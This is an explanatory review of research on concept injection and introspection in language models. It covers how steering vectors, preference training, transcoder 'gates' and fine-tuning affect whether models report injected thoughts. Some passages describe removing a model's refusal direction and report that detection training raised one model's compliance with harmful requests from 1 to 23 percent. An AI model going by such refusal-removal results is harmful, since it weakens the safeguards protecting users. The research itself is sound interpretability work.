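Gemma's base model did not distinguish injection trials from control trials. At injection strengths up to 4, it reported detection in 39.5 to 41.7 percent of injection trials and 42.3 percent of control trials. The post-trained model reported detection in 38.2 percent of injection trials, no more than the base model. The improvement came entirely from the control trials, where the rate fell from 42.3 percent to zero.

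To find out which stage of training is responsible, the team tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions of the model from every stage. Its post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The base and supervised versions both had many false positives. These fell to about zero only after DPO, while the model still detected some injections.

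The team then trained the supervised version themselves on 5,000 of OLMo's preference pairs, varying one ingredient at a time:

| Training applied to the supervised version | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| Another method that contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| Imitating the better answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO with better and worse assigned at random | +0.6 |
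| DPO with better and worse swapped | −21.8 |

So the model has to learn which answer in a pair is better, and seeing good answers isn't enough. The subject of the pairs matters little. Pairs from a single area, such as code or mathematics, produced some discrimination, and removing any one area preserved most of it. Multilingual pairs alone worked as well as the full set. It appears that nobody trained OLMo to detect injections and that the behaviour is a side effect of learning to prefer some answers over others. The team doesn't know how that happens.

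A negative score means the model claimed detection less often with an injection than without one. Some of this drop may come from the grading, which counts garbled replies as failures to detect. A loss of confidence could also lower the score of a model already inclined to say "yes".

These results support a sceptical reading in one respect. An injection can't change a model's answer much if the model already says "yes" 42 percent of the time without one. Preference training makes the model firmly answer "no", and what looks like detection could be the injection weakening that tendency.

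But a firmer "no" doesn't explain why post-training also improved the model's naming of the injected concept. When the team wrote the claim of detection for the model, the base version of Gemma named the right concept at most 15.2 percent of the time at strengths up to 4, while the post-trained version did so 64.8 percent of the time at strength 4. The comparison is imperfect because the team computed separate vectors from each version's activations. The base model's vectors may be worse, since a model that isn't preparing to answer "Tell me about garlic" may represent garlic less clearly at the end of the prompt.

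DPO also can't be the whole explanation for Gemma. Applying it to Gemma's base model produced a difference of at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's post-trained version.

### Testing for a single "yes" direction

Some concept vectors might happen to point partly in a direction that makes Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to any question. If garlic's vector does and silk's doesn't, Gemma would seem to detect garlic but not silk, even though it had detected neither. Macar and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways.

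For the first test, they divided the concepts into 242 that Gemma detected at least 32 percent of the time and 258 that it detected less often. Subtracting the average vector of the second group from that of the first gives a direction d. Any concept vector v then splits into two parts:

v = (the part of v along d) + (the remainder)

The team exchanged one part or the other between the two groups and measured detection again:

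| | Better-detected concepts | Worse-detected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Part along d exchanged | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Remainder exchanged | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Exchanging the part along d moved the two groups roughly halfway to trading places, and so did exchanging the remainder. If only d mattered, the first exchange would have made them trade places completely and the second would have changed nothing.

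This test depends on the choice of d. If there is a single "yes" direction and d only partly overlaps with it, the remainder would contain the rest of that direction, and both exchanges would work. The team repeated the test with the direction that best predicts detection rates in a linear model, and the remainder mattered even more. That makes a single direction less likely, but it doesn't rule out a third candidate.

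Their other test avoids the problem. They took two concepts, A and B, and injected the difference A − B in some trials and its exact opposite, B − A, in others. If a single direction controlled whether Gemma answered "yes", one vector would push toward "yes" and the other away from it, wherever that direction lay, so Gemma should detect at most one of the two. Gemma detected both vectors in 23.3 percent of cases for pairs of better-detected concepts, and in 3.2 percent for pairs of worse-detected concepts.

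A single "yes" direction therefore can't be the full explanation. However, opposite vectors of the same length disturb the network by the same amount, so we would expect the same result if injection unsettles the model's answer in some general way. Evidence against that account has to come from other results, such as the weak relationship between a vector's length and detection.

The direction d explains about 31 percent of the variance between concepts. It separates coding, science and concrete objects from abstract ideas, self-correction and questions about the model's identity. When the team steered Gemma along d on ordinary prompts, its replies became more assertive and enthusiastic and less cautious. Gemma may therefore report garlic more readily than irony partly because the garlic vector makes it more assertive, and so more likely to say "yes".

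### How an injection turns off the "no"

To find which components determine the model's answer, the team ran injection trials and reset one component at a time to its average value from trials without an injection. Resetting the MLP at layer 45, eight layers after the injection, had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0 to 24.2 percent. The team also copied each component's activity from an injection trial into a normal one, and only this MLP noticeably raised detection by itself. In the base model, neither resetting nor copying any component had a meaningful effect.

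They then looked inside the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained stand-in for an MLP layer that breaks the layer's computation into many features (262,000 per layer here). Only a few features are active at a time, so researchers can often guess what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Macar and colleagues identified the 200 features that push the answer most strongly toward "no" and called them gates. In ordinary text, the most important one, in layer 45, responds to the words leading up to an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no" or "a resounding NO". On the detection question, it is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the vector has its normal sign or the opposite one. This pattern is much weaker in the base model.

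The gates get their input from features in earlier layers, especially layer 38, which comes right after the injection. These features, which the team calls evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and each responds to particular directions. Some are specific to a subject, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others respond to interjections and changes of topic in informal writing. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and each contributes very little.

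On this account, the injected vector activates many evidence carriers, they turn down the gates, and the "no" loses its support. The main causal tests either reset a group of features to their normal values during an injection trial or copied their values from an injection trial into a normal one:

| Features | Detection when reset in injection trials | Detection when copied into normal trials |
|---|---|---|
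| 200 gates | 39.5% → 10.1% | Up to 25.1% |
| About 441,000 evidence carriers | 38.6% → 13.8% | About 10.5% |
| 200 features that push most toward "yes" | No meaningful change | Near zero |

Resetting the gates predictably reduces detection. The team chose these features because they favour "no", so turning them back up should produce more "no" answers, whatever had turned them down. The bottom row is more informative. If injection worked by activating features that promote "yes", resetting the strongest of them should have reduced detection, but it didn't.

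The team tested the link between the two groups by resetting the evidence carriers for six concepts and measuring the main gate's activity. It roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950, so the carriers do suppress the gate. Resetting features with little predicted influence on the gate had almost no effect.

However, the same thing happened with "monuments", a concept that Gemma never detects. More generally, the main gate's activity correlates strongly with the strength of the injection (−0.85) but only weakly with detection (−0.23), so it is a poor indicator of whether Gemma will report a concept. The other gates may account for part of the difference, but the diagram of carriers and gates doesn't yet explain why Gemma reports garlic and not monuments.

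### A separate route to the name

Gemma's internals suggest why Qwen 235B and Llama 405B could detect an injection without identifying the concept. Gemma detects injections best when they are made in the middle layers. When the team starts Gemma's answer with a claim of detection, its ability to name the concept keeps improving as the injection moves toward the last layers. A vector added late can easily make the model output the matching word, but it has few layers left in which to affect the gates.

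Resetting the gates reduced detection by about three quarters but lowered the rate of correct names after a prefilled claim only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. Information about the concept evidently reaches the answer by other routes.

Detecting an injected concept and naming it aren't completely independent. Resetting the evidence carriers reduced correct naming to 38.3 percent, as one would expect if many carriers are specific to a subject. Among detected injections, Gemma also named the concept correctly more often for concepts it detected in at least 90 percent of trials (66.1 percent) than for those it seldom detected (46.9 percent).

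### Making the "no" easier to overcome

If Gemma detects injected concepts but tends to answer "no" anyway, weakening that tendency should increase correct detections without adding many false positives. Weakening the model's learned refusals raised detection at an injection strength of 2 from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false positives from zero to 7.3 percent.

The team also gave Gemma and four other models extra preference training, using about 1,000 pairs per condition. When the preferred answers described the model as having some functional counterpart to human inner states, detection improved in all five models and false positives stayed near zero. When the preferred answers were only emotional in style, false positives rose sharply. The improvement therefore depended on the content of the training, and a more expressive style wasn't enough.

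Their most effective intervention was a single trained vector, which they added to the output of one MLP layer. They trained it on 400 concepts so that, when a concept was injected, Gemma would say "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and name the word, and would otherwise deny an injection. The vector worked best at layer 29, where it raised detection on 100 new concepts by 74.7 percentage points and complete successes by 54.7 points, still with no false positives.

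The trained vector is the same in every trial, so it carries no information about whether there has been an injection. Gemma's own processing must already distinguish injection trials from controls, and a constant shift can make that distinction visible in its answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" is −12 in control trials and −3 in injection trials. Gemma will then answer "yes" in about 5 percent of injection trials. If the vector adds 6 to both differences, they become −6 and +3, and Gemma answers "yes" in 95 percent of injection trials but only 0.25 percent of controls.

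That is roughly how Macar and colleagues understand their vector. The logit lens shows that it contains a general push toward "YES", and the main gate matters less when the vector is in place. They conclude that Gemma has more introspective capacity than it normally shows. The evidence does show that the two kinds of trial differ more than Gemma's usual answers suggest. But the difference could equally be between a disturbed and an undisturbed "no", and a constant push toward "YES" would reveal that just as well.

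The vector made Gemma much better at reporting injections but worse at two other kinds of self-report. When a hint had changed its answer, the share of cases in which Gemma reported using the hint fell from 37.5 to 21.5 percent on one set of exam questions and from 44.6 to 19.4 percent on another. Gemma also detected less often that someone else had written its previous reply, with the rate falling from 36.3 to 16.1 percent. Its replies were only about half as long, which the team attributes to the short, confident sentences they used as training targets.

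### Another team's search for the mechanism

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, object that the transcoder used in this work only approximates the layer it replaces, so its features may not be the ones the model uses. They also object that the detection rates depend on another language model's judgement of free-form replies. Their own experiment uses neither a transcoder nor a judge model. They list ten labelled tokens, inject a concept at one of them or at none, and read the answer from the logits of the ten labels and "none".

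The tests used Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. On average over six labelling schemes, the models found the right token in 44 to 66 percent of injection trials, where guessing among the ten positions would give 10 percent. They correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 percent of trials without an injection. Each model was tested on 100 of the 300 concepts on which it had done best in a preliminary round, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary concepts.

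In each model, Zou and colleagues found a set of 32 attention heads in the middle layers that affects whether the model reports any position. When they set these heads to their values from a trial without an injection, the model answered "none" more often. One or two heads in a later layer affect which position it names. When the first set's values came from an injection at one token and the later heads' values came from an injection at another, the model usually named the position that matched the later heads' values.

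Macar and colleagues found no attention head that mattered much by itself, and removing a whole layer of attention barely affected detection in Gemma 27B. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Zou and colleagues, who changed 32 heads at once, spread over several layers. Their task also relies on attention to carry information from a single token to the answer, whereas in a design like Lindsey's the MLPs can respond to the vector at the same token where it is added.

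Both teams found that the components that determine whether the model reports something differ from those that determine what it reports. Zou and colleagues' controls are at least as useful for the debate about general disturbance. When the experimenters injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, the models found the position less often than chance, so the size of the disturbance isn't enough for them to locate it. When the experimenters instead replaced a listed token with the concept's word and injected nothing, the models seldom chose it. So in this task they weren't simply looking for an out-of-place word, although a single ordinary word is much less conspicuous than the typos that had fooled Qwen 2.5 14B.

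### Does losing a "no" count as introspection?

Macar and colleagues argue that Gemma's reports depend on its internal state in a way that shallow explanations can't account for. A push along a single "yes" direction doesn't explain the results with opposite vectors, and a wish to talk about the concept doesn't explain the results with the anti-reward prompt. They instead attribute the reports to an anomaly detector that combines weak evidence from many directions into a decision. They admit that it is hard to distinguish simulated introspection from real introspection, or even to define the difference. The conference summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a "limited but mechanistically grounded ability" to recognise some internal changes.

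Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection and introspection aren't mutually exclusive. They say a report of a change inside the model meets Lindsey's criteria for introspection if it is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into an answer. Their evidence on the last condition comes from the two groups of heads. Even when the later heads have the information about the position, the model tends not to report it if the earlier heads behave as they would without an injection.

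The best reply is that, even if the whole circuit is accepted, neither the gates nor the evidence carriers obviously represent the fact that a thought is out of place. The main gate responds when "no" is about to appear in advertisements, interviews and sports reports, so it isn't specific to questions about the model's mind. The evidence carriers respond to geology or to interjections. Gemma may say "yes" because the injection interferes with its learned tendency to say "no". If so, "detect" describes the experimenter's question better than it describes what Gemma does. When the team copied the gates' values into trials with no injection, Gemma still reported a thought up to a quarter of the time.

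That last result is weaker than it sounds, because one can fool any detector by triggering its last stage directly. The differences between concepts are harder for the sceptic to explain. If any disturbance could break a learned "no", the model would not keep saying no through 100 injections of silk but stop under every injection of garlic. The anomaly account also has trouble with these differences. Irony and scepticism arguably suit a conversation about whether a model can observe its own mind, so an anomaly detector might not flag them. But that can't explain why the model misses silk and pillows, which suit the conversation no better than garlic does.

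A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compared the mechanism to how models learn to refuse some requests. In the commenter's own research, a base model already represented sensitive content, and post-training only connected that representation to a new response. If the same is true here, preference training has linked existing signals to an answer about injected thoughts, and the model would not need a mechanism devoted to introspection. This is close to what Lindsey called the most prosaic explanation of his Claude results, that they come from several narrow circuits that may rely on mechanisms with other purposes.

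Some of the signal is separate from the learned "no". In *Introspection via localization*, the experimenter wrote the model's "yes" in advance, and the same Gemma model then picked out the sentence with the injection almost every time. The gates can't explain this result, because the "yes" was already given and there was no denial to switch off.

Measuring the gates on other questions would help explain the "yes". One could ask Gemma whether the Earth is flat, make the same injection and measure the same 200 features. If their activity fell as much as it does on the detection question, the injection would be weakening a general mechanism for saying "no". If it held steady, the carriers would have to be acting on something specific to the question about injected thoughts. Injecting "bread" into a conversation about baking would test whether the mechanism detects anomalies, since an anomaly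 detector should not turn down the gates when the concept fits the conversation. One could also check whether "Trial 30", which produces a report of apples without any injection, turns down the same gates.

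## Models taught to detect injections

In the Gemma 27B study, one trained vector, used in every trial, made the model report many more injections without increasing false positives. Other researchers have fine-tuned models to report injections or put worked examples in the prompt. Some of the resulting models detect more than 90 percent of injections, including injections of concepts that were not used in training.

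Such scores are weaker evidence about the original model than they appear. An injection always changes the activations, so they contain some information about it. Researchers could train a small separate program to distinguish activations recorded with and without injections, but nobody would credit the language model with that program's answers. Fine-tuning can build much the same program inside the model, whereas adding a constant vector is far less able to do so. A high score after fine-tuning shows that information about the injection can reach the answer and that the model can learn to report it, which it may not have done before fine-tuning.

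### From one small model to seven

Lindsey had left open whether explicit training would help. In November 2025, Joshua Fonseca Rivera tried it on DeepSeek 7B, a small open-weight chat model. The experiment added the vector only to the last token of the prompt, at layer 20 of 30, so the vector could not keep pushing the concept's name into the reply. *Training models to detect activation steering* gives the results:

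| | Before training | After training, new concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.2% | 95% |
| Correct identification | 0.4% | 85% |
| False positives | 6.7% | 0% (60 trials) |

The model scored only 7.5 percentage points lower on new concepts, such as "tornado" and "octopus", than on those used in training, so it had not simply memorised a list of vectors.

Before training, the model usually replied that an AI language model can't detect thoughts. It did better when the prompt contained examples or gave it a different persona, and Fonseca Rivera infers that post-training had suppressed an ability the model already had. The post gives no figures for those prompts, and the table doesn't support the inference, since the untrained model claimed an injection more often when there was none than when there was one.

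Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, the later version of the study, extended the training to seven models. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them. Half of the roughly 14,000 examples were ordinary instructions, which they included to preserve the model's other skills. The rest covered 500 concepts and included trials with no injection or with a random vector, where the right answer was "no". They then tested 121 new concepts:

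| Model | Detection before | Detection after | Correct identification after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

DeepSeek did much worse than in the first version. The new test was broader and included items such as chess notation and words from 13 languages, but Gemma did well on all of these. Fonseca Rivera and Africa don't know why the same training works so much better in some models than in others.

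None of the seven models gave a false positive in the main test's 125 control trials, though the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 percent. In a separate test of where in the prompt to inject, the trained Gemma had false positive rates of 4 to 6 percent. A version of Gemma trained with injections a quarter of the way through its layers reported an injection in every trial, whether or not there was one.

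### What the trained models respond to

Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain with a standard result from statistics why detection should be easy to learn. Suppose the activations h at the injection point vary from prompt to prompt around an expected value μ, with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how much they vary in each direction. If the vector v is known, the best detector computes

score = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

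and answers "yes" when the score passes a threshold. The formula subtracts what the prompt would normally produce and measures how far the rest points along v, giving more weight to directions in which activations seldom vary. How well the detector works depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, where s is the injection strength:

SNR = s · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

For example, an injection of length 5 has a ratio of 0.5 along a direction where activations have a standard deviation of 10, but a ratio of 5 along a direction where the standard deviation is 1.

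The formula predicts a sharp threshold, and Gemma's detection rate did jump from 0 percent at strength 0.5 to 56 percent at strength 1 and 94 percent at strength 2, but many other mechanisms would produce a similar jump. More importantly, a fixed calculation, much like the threshold rule Singh and colleagues describe, could detect injections very accurately without any second-order representation. Such a calculation can't fully explain the results, because the formula requires v in advance and the trained models also recognise new concepts. They must be using something that concept vectors have in common, and to name the concept they can use the model's existing ability to turn a concept into a word.

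To find out what the vectors have in common, Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed vectors in other ways and gave them all the same length. They compared each with the vector from the training method by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones:

| How they computed the vector | Similarity to the training method | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages (training method) | 1.00 | 89% |
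| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

They conclude that Gemma learned to detect particular directions and did not become a general anomaly detector. But the training had taught it to answer "no" to random vectors, which partly explains why it doesn't report them. Its failure to detect vectors found by principal component analysis is also ambiguous, because that method finds the direction in which activations vary most across prompts about a concept, and that direction may not represent the concept. One could check whether injecting those vectors makes the model write about the concept. If it does, and the model still fails to detect them, then it has learned to recognise a type of vector rather than injected concepts in general.

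In the trained Gemma, different concepts injected at layer 28 cause disturbances that gradually turn toward one shared direction on the way to the last layer. A single linear formula predicts the final disturbance from the injected vector fairly well. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa added the predicted disturbance directly at the last layer, the detection probability was 0.50, the same as with a normal injection. Adding the original vector there had no such effect.

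A similar formula works for Gemma before fine-tuning, but the direction it predicts doesn't trigger detections in the fine-tuned model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa infer that fine-tuning redirects an existing process. That is plausible, though the existing process may just be the ordinary way a disturbance spreads through later layers. Their forum summary, *Steering Awareness*, goes further and calls detection a latent capability "not too far from the surface". The model learned detection quickly, which is some evidence for this, but it would also learn a simple detector quickly from scratch.

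### Training without a yes-or-no question

Fonseca Rivera and Africa don't report testing whether injection also makes their trained models say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Hahami and colleagues designed *Introspection Fine-Tuning* (July 2026) around that problem. They started from a correlation of 0.999 between Llama 8B's shifts on the detection question and on plain factual questions. The two shifts were also almost equal in size, which shows a yes-bias. The correlation alone wouldn't show this, since it would be just as high if the shift on the detection question were always twice as large.

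An appendix to the paper cites the same figures as proof that Llama's "yes" reflects real sensitivity to the injection. This reasoning is backwards, because real detection should change Llama's answers to the detection question but not to the factual one.

They therefore used two tasks from the revised Llama study, finding the injected sentence (localization) and picking which of two sentences was injected more strongly. A model can't solve either task just by tending to answer yes. Hahami and colleagues call the tasks "confound-free", while *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) says only that localization reduces some of the confounding in yes-or-no tests. The more cautious description is better, because Qwen 2.5 14B readily chose a sentence with typos over the injected one.

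They trained three Llama models on the first task only. Each example had ten sentences, one of them with an injection, and the model learned to give its number. The prompt always supplied the claim of detection, so the training never taught the models to decide whether there had been an injection. Tests on 50 new concepts, averaged over layers and strengths, gave these results:

| Model | Finding the sentence (chance 10%) | Comparing strengths (chance 50%) |
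|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% → 60.6% | 30.2% → 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% → 34.7% | 41.6% → 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% → 28.3% | 44.1% → 48.1% |

The smallest model gained the most, but the training may explain this more than any difference between the models. The injection layers listed for training run from 0 to 15, which covers all of the 1B model but only the first half of the 8B model. The tests covered both halves of the 8B model.

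Training on random vectors instead of concept vectors raised the 1B model's accuracy only to 14.9 percent and didn't help the larger models. Nobody had taught these models to ignore random vectors, so this is better evidence that the direction of a disturbance matters than the Gemma result is. It also fits Zou and colleagues' finding that untrained models can't locate random vectors of the same length.

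Hahami and colleagues say that the ability generalises to comparing injection strengths. Their best result came from a variant that also trained the 1B model to name the concept, which raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 52.2 percent, barely above chance. Before training, the 1B model, like the 8B model, had tended to pick the weaker injection, and on average the training mostly removed that tendency.

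The averages obscure some real transfer. At its best setting, the 1B model went from 49.9 to 100 percent, so it must have stayed well below 50 percent at others. But even perfect transfer between these two tasks would be weak evidence of a general ability to read internal states, because a model can solve both by picking the sentence with the largest disturbance.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

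A team in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, taught five open-weight models to detect injections without changing their weights. The team prompted each model with a conversation in which every user message received an injection and every scripted reply gave the correct answer. The model had to give the last answer itself. To make injection strengths comparable across models, the team found the strongest injection at which each model could still do simple arithmetic, and scaled the injections to that limit.

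In one task, the model had to say whether the injection was in an early, middle or late layer, and in another, whether its strength was low, medium or high. In the remaining two, it had to change its answer if it sensed a particular emotion, such as anger, either by doubling the answer to a sum or by summarising the US constitutional amendment after the one requested. Other emotions were injected as decoys.

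| Model | Layer | Strength | Doubling the sum | Next amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Near perfect | Near perfect | Learned | Learned |
| Qwen3 32B | Perfect at best | Near perfect | Learned | Not learned |
| Qwen3 8B | Third best | Fairly good but uneven | Not learned | Not learned |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Above chance | Weaker | Often doubled when it shouldn't | Not learned |
| OLMo 3 7B | Above chance | Weaker | Not learned | Not learned |

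Accuracy on layers and strengths rose with the number of examples, and the strongest models improved markedly with only a handful. Some of the improvement came from learning the answer format. With few examples, all the models except Gemma scored below chance on the layer task, because they gave much of their probability to words such as "Sure" and "Please". Learning the format can't raise a score above chance, which is one in three, so the later gains must come from the injections. Gemma and Qwen3 32B also handled strengths that hadn't appeared in the examples, and Qwen3 32B handled most new layers too.

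These results are better evidence about the original models than fine-tuning results are, because the weights stay the same. Gemma could even do the amendment task with just the instruction and no examples. It did well with anger, joy, sadness and love but much worse with fear and disgust.

The amendment task also avoids the objection that steering simply puts a word into the answer, since a vector for anger doesn't favour the Thirteenth Amendment over the Twelfth. However, the team injected the vector into the user's message, which may have made the message seem angry, so a model could follow the rule by judging the user's tone. Sending an angrily worded request with no injection would test this. If Gemma still skipped to the next amendment, it would be responding to anger regardless of the source.

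### Does the training carry over to anything else?

If training gave a model a general awareness of its own states, the model might also use it when nobody asks about injections. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested this by steering models toward wrong answers on 150 factual questions. All five models gave the wrong answer more often after detection training than before. The rate rose from 14.1 to 39.6 percent in Gemma 2 9B and from 24.2 to 28.6 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B.

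Part of the increase in targeted wrong answers comes from the trained models staying fluent where the untrained ones produced nonsense, which doesn't count as a targeted wrong answer. The test also included no instruction to resist and no question about whether the models had noticed anything. Still, there is no sign that the trained models used what they had learned to protect their answers. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal contributes to the models' reports of injections without affecting the rest of the computation.

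The training also cut Gemma's score on grade-school maths problems from 82.8 to 13.0 percent, and raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with, without any steering, from 1 to 23 percent. Models changed this much are a poor guide to what the originals could do. Hahami and colleagues' training did much less damage, with only small losses on general knowledge in the conditions that worked best.

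Neither fine-tuning study tested a trained model on Singh and colleagues' obsession prompt. *Steering Awareness* came closest, with a test that combined an injection of one concept with a text about another. Gemma named the injected concept 70 percent of the time and otherwise tended to miss the injection. Every trial contained an injection, so the test can't show whether strange text alone would lead the model to report one falsely. A model that detects only added vectors should not make that error.

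A harder test would be whether the fine-tuned models can detect states that arise without an injection, such as a conflict caused by an ambiguous prompt. Hahami and colleagues leave that question open. The only evidence so far comes from the trained vector in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which made Gemma 27B worse at reporting its use of hints and at recognising replies it hadn't written. Researchers could run both tests on the models before and after fine-tuning, without injecting anything.

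## The Eleos AI re-run of these experiments on many models

Studies of concept injection differ in so many ways that it is often hard to tell whether their results conflict. For example, two studies of Llama 405B had seemingly opposite results, but the experimenters had injected concepts at different layers. To address this problem, Shiller ran existing experimental setups on a wide range of models. He published the results, code and data in December 2026 through Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally.

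Shiller calls the current results "fairly messy", even though the re-run used the same setups on many models. This suggests that differences in method are not the main reason for the disagreements. Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, which generally undermines the case for it. Shiller also concludes that researchers with private access to models now have to show that their models are different, because the most plausible candidates for introspection are models that outsiders can't inject concepts into.

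### Two reasons to say "no"

The question "Do you detect an injected thought?" assumes that the model has thoughts. A model may answer "no" because it finds nothing unusual, or because post-training has taught it that an AI has no mental states. DeepSeek 7B usually gave the second kind of answer before Fonseca Rivera trained it to detect injections. Shiller examines how denials based on a model's identity as an AI relate to its accurate responses.

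The usual scoring treats both kinds of "no" alike. On a control trial, a model that denies having thoughts gets the right answer whether or not it can detect anything. Suppose a model issues this denial in 80 percent of all trials. In the other 20 percent it relies on a good detector, which catches 90 percent of injections and gives a false alarm on 10 percent of controls. The experimenter will then see

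detection rate = 0.2 × 90% = 18%

false positive rate = 0.2 × 10% = 2%

A model that never denied having thoughts but had a much poorer detector could produce the same figures. The false alarms would also be easy to miss, because an experiment with 30 control trials would show none about 55 percent of the time.

In this example, the denials cut both rates to a fifth. This makes the detector look worse than it is, but it can't create a difference between injection trials and controls. A difference can appear without any detection if the injection itself disturbs how the model describes itself. Suppose a model detects nothing, denies having thoughts in 99 percent of control trials, and otherwise guesses according to the 50 percent odds in the prompt. It will say "yes" in 0.5 percent of controls. If an injection makes it talk less like an AI assistant, so that the denials fall to 60 percent,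 it will say "yes" in 20 percent of injection trials.

Those figures look much like Claude's, and steering could supply the name of the concept. The control questions would have to be about minds to expose the problem, because a model can stop describing itself as a machine without thoughts and still correctly answer questions about spiders or the shape of the Earth.

### Can an injection change how a model describes itself?

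Independent evidence suggests that changes to a model's activations can have this effect. Keeling (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, found that safety fine-tuning makes models less inclined to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects, and reduces their expressions of spiritual belief. Removing the direction in activation space that drives learned refusals reversed these changes, as did steering the model along a "consciousness" vector.

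Neither intervention impaired the models' theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. A model's claims about who has a mind can therefore change a great deal without any change in its ability to reason about minds. By analogy, a model might become more willing to report its internal states without gaining better access to them. But Keeling steered with a vector chosen for its connection to consciousness, and a vector for "garlic" may not have a similar effect.

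Some earlier controls, designed to test for a yes-bias, are also relevant here. Under injection, Qwen 235B answered "yes" more often to the question about having hands than to the one about Donald Trump and the cow. Claiming to feel its hands conflicts with a model's description of itself as an AI, while a claim about a cow doesn't, so injection could have caused the gap by disturbing that self-description. Alternatively, the story about hands may simply have been more plausible to Qwen.

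By contrast, the evidence suggests that injection didn't make Claude forget it was an AI. Half of Lindsey's control questions were about the model itself, and injection didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to them more often. If Claude had forgotten, it should sometimes have said that it gets tired. Only a change too small to affect the written answers could have gone unnoticed.

Keeling's findings suggest a more sensitive control. Because the training affects models' answers about animals and natural objects as well as about themselves, one could inject "garlic" and ask whether a river or an insect has a mind. If the model became more likely to answer yes, the injection would be weakening a general tendency not to attribute minds. If those answers stayed the same while reports of injected thoughts increased, that explanation would be much less plausible.

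### What happens when the denials weaken

Removing refusals also made Gemma 27B report many more injections, with detection rising from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false positives from zero to 7.3 percent. It is tempting to read this as Gemma finally admitting what it had known all along. The odds of "yes" on injection trials rose by a factor of

(0.638 / 0.362) ÷ (0.108 / 0.892) ≈ 15

If the odds of a false positive on control trials rose by the same factor, a final rate of 7.3 percent implies a starting rate of about 0.5 percent. At that starting rate, a hundred trials would produce no false positives more often than not. So the figures are roughly what one would expect if removing refusals made Gemma more willing to say "yes" in general without improving its detection. The calculation is approximate because the rates are averages over concepts that Gemma detects to very different degrees.

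This supports the idea that denials keep Gemma's detection rate low. It doesn't establish whether injection trials differ from controls because the model detects the injection, or because the injection disrupts its "no" answer or its description of itself.

Prompts can also weaken denials. The informative text that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used helped Qwen 32B report injections, but it made Llama 3.3 70B answer "yes" in nearly every trial without an injection. Llama's answers became worse, apparently because the text led it to respond as if it could introspect. Changing how a model describes itself can therefore reveal a signal in one model but only replace one uninformative answer with another in a different model.

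A reader of the LessWrong post by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues saw their result less as evidence of self-awareness than as a sign that "surface denials are a bad readout of what's really represented". That seems right, but it applies equally to a model's "yes", because if training on self-description can make a model deny a state it represents, it can also make a model claim one it doesn't. Comparing answers with and without an injection is more informative than either answer alone, provided the injection hasn't also changed how the model describes itself.

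In localization tests, the experimenter has already written the "yes", so the model's accuracy can't come from a change in how willing it is to claim a mental life.

Sorting the written replies by the reason the model gives can also separate the two kinds of "no". "I don't notice anything on this trial" is easy to tell apart from "As an AI, I don't have thoughts". If injection mostly reduced the second kind of reply, a disturbance in how the model describes itself would be a better explanation than detection. The stated reason may not be the real one, but this check takes little work because most experiments have already saved the replies.

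### How much do the other explanations explain?

Shiller also tests several hypotheses that don't involve introspection to see how much of the data each can explain, and concludes that together such factors can produce "much of the appearance of true metacognitive access". Explanations of this type include generic anomaly detection, which Singh and colleagues favour, and the loss of confidence that Sridharan found. They are alternatives to introspection, but more than one can apply to the same reply. For example, a loss of confidence could produce the "yes" while steering produces the name of the concept.

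An account that combines several explanations, such as a yes-bias in one model, a loss of confidence in another and a disturbed self-description in a third, could fit almost any set of results after the fact. It would be more convincing if it predicted results in advance. For example, researchers could measure how firmly each model answers various questions and how far injection moves those answers, then use these figures to predict the detection rates of models they hadn't yet tested. Introspection would then be needed only to explain results that these predictions didn't account for.

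The introspective account has the same weakness. Lindsey suggests that models introspect through several narrow mechanisms used in different contexts, which could also fit almost any pattern of successes and failures. Both sides would therefore expect messy results.

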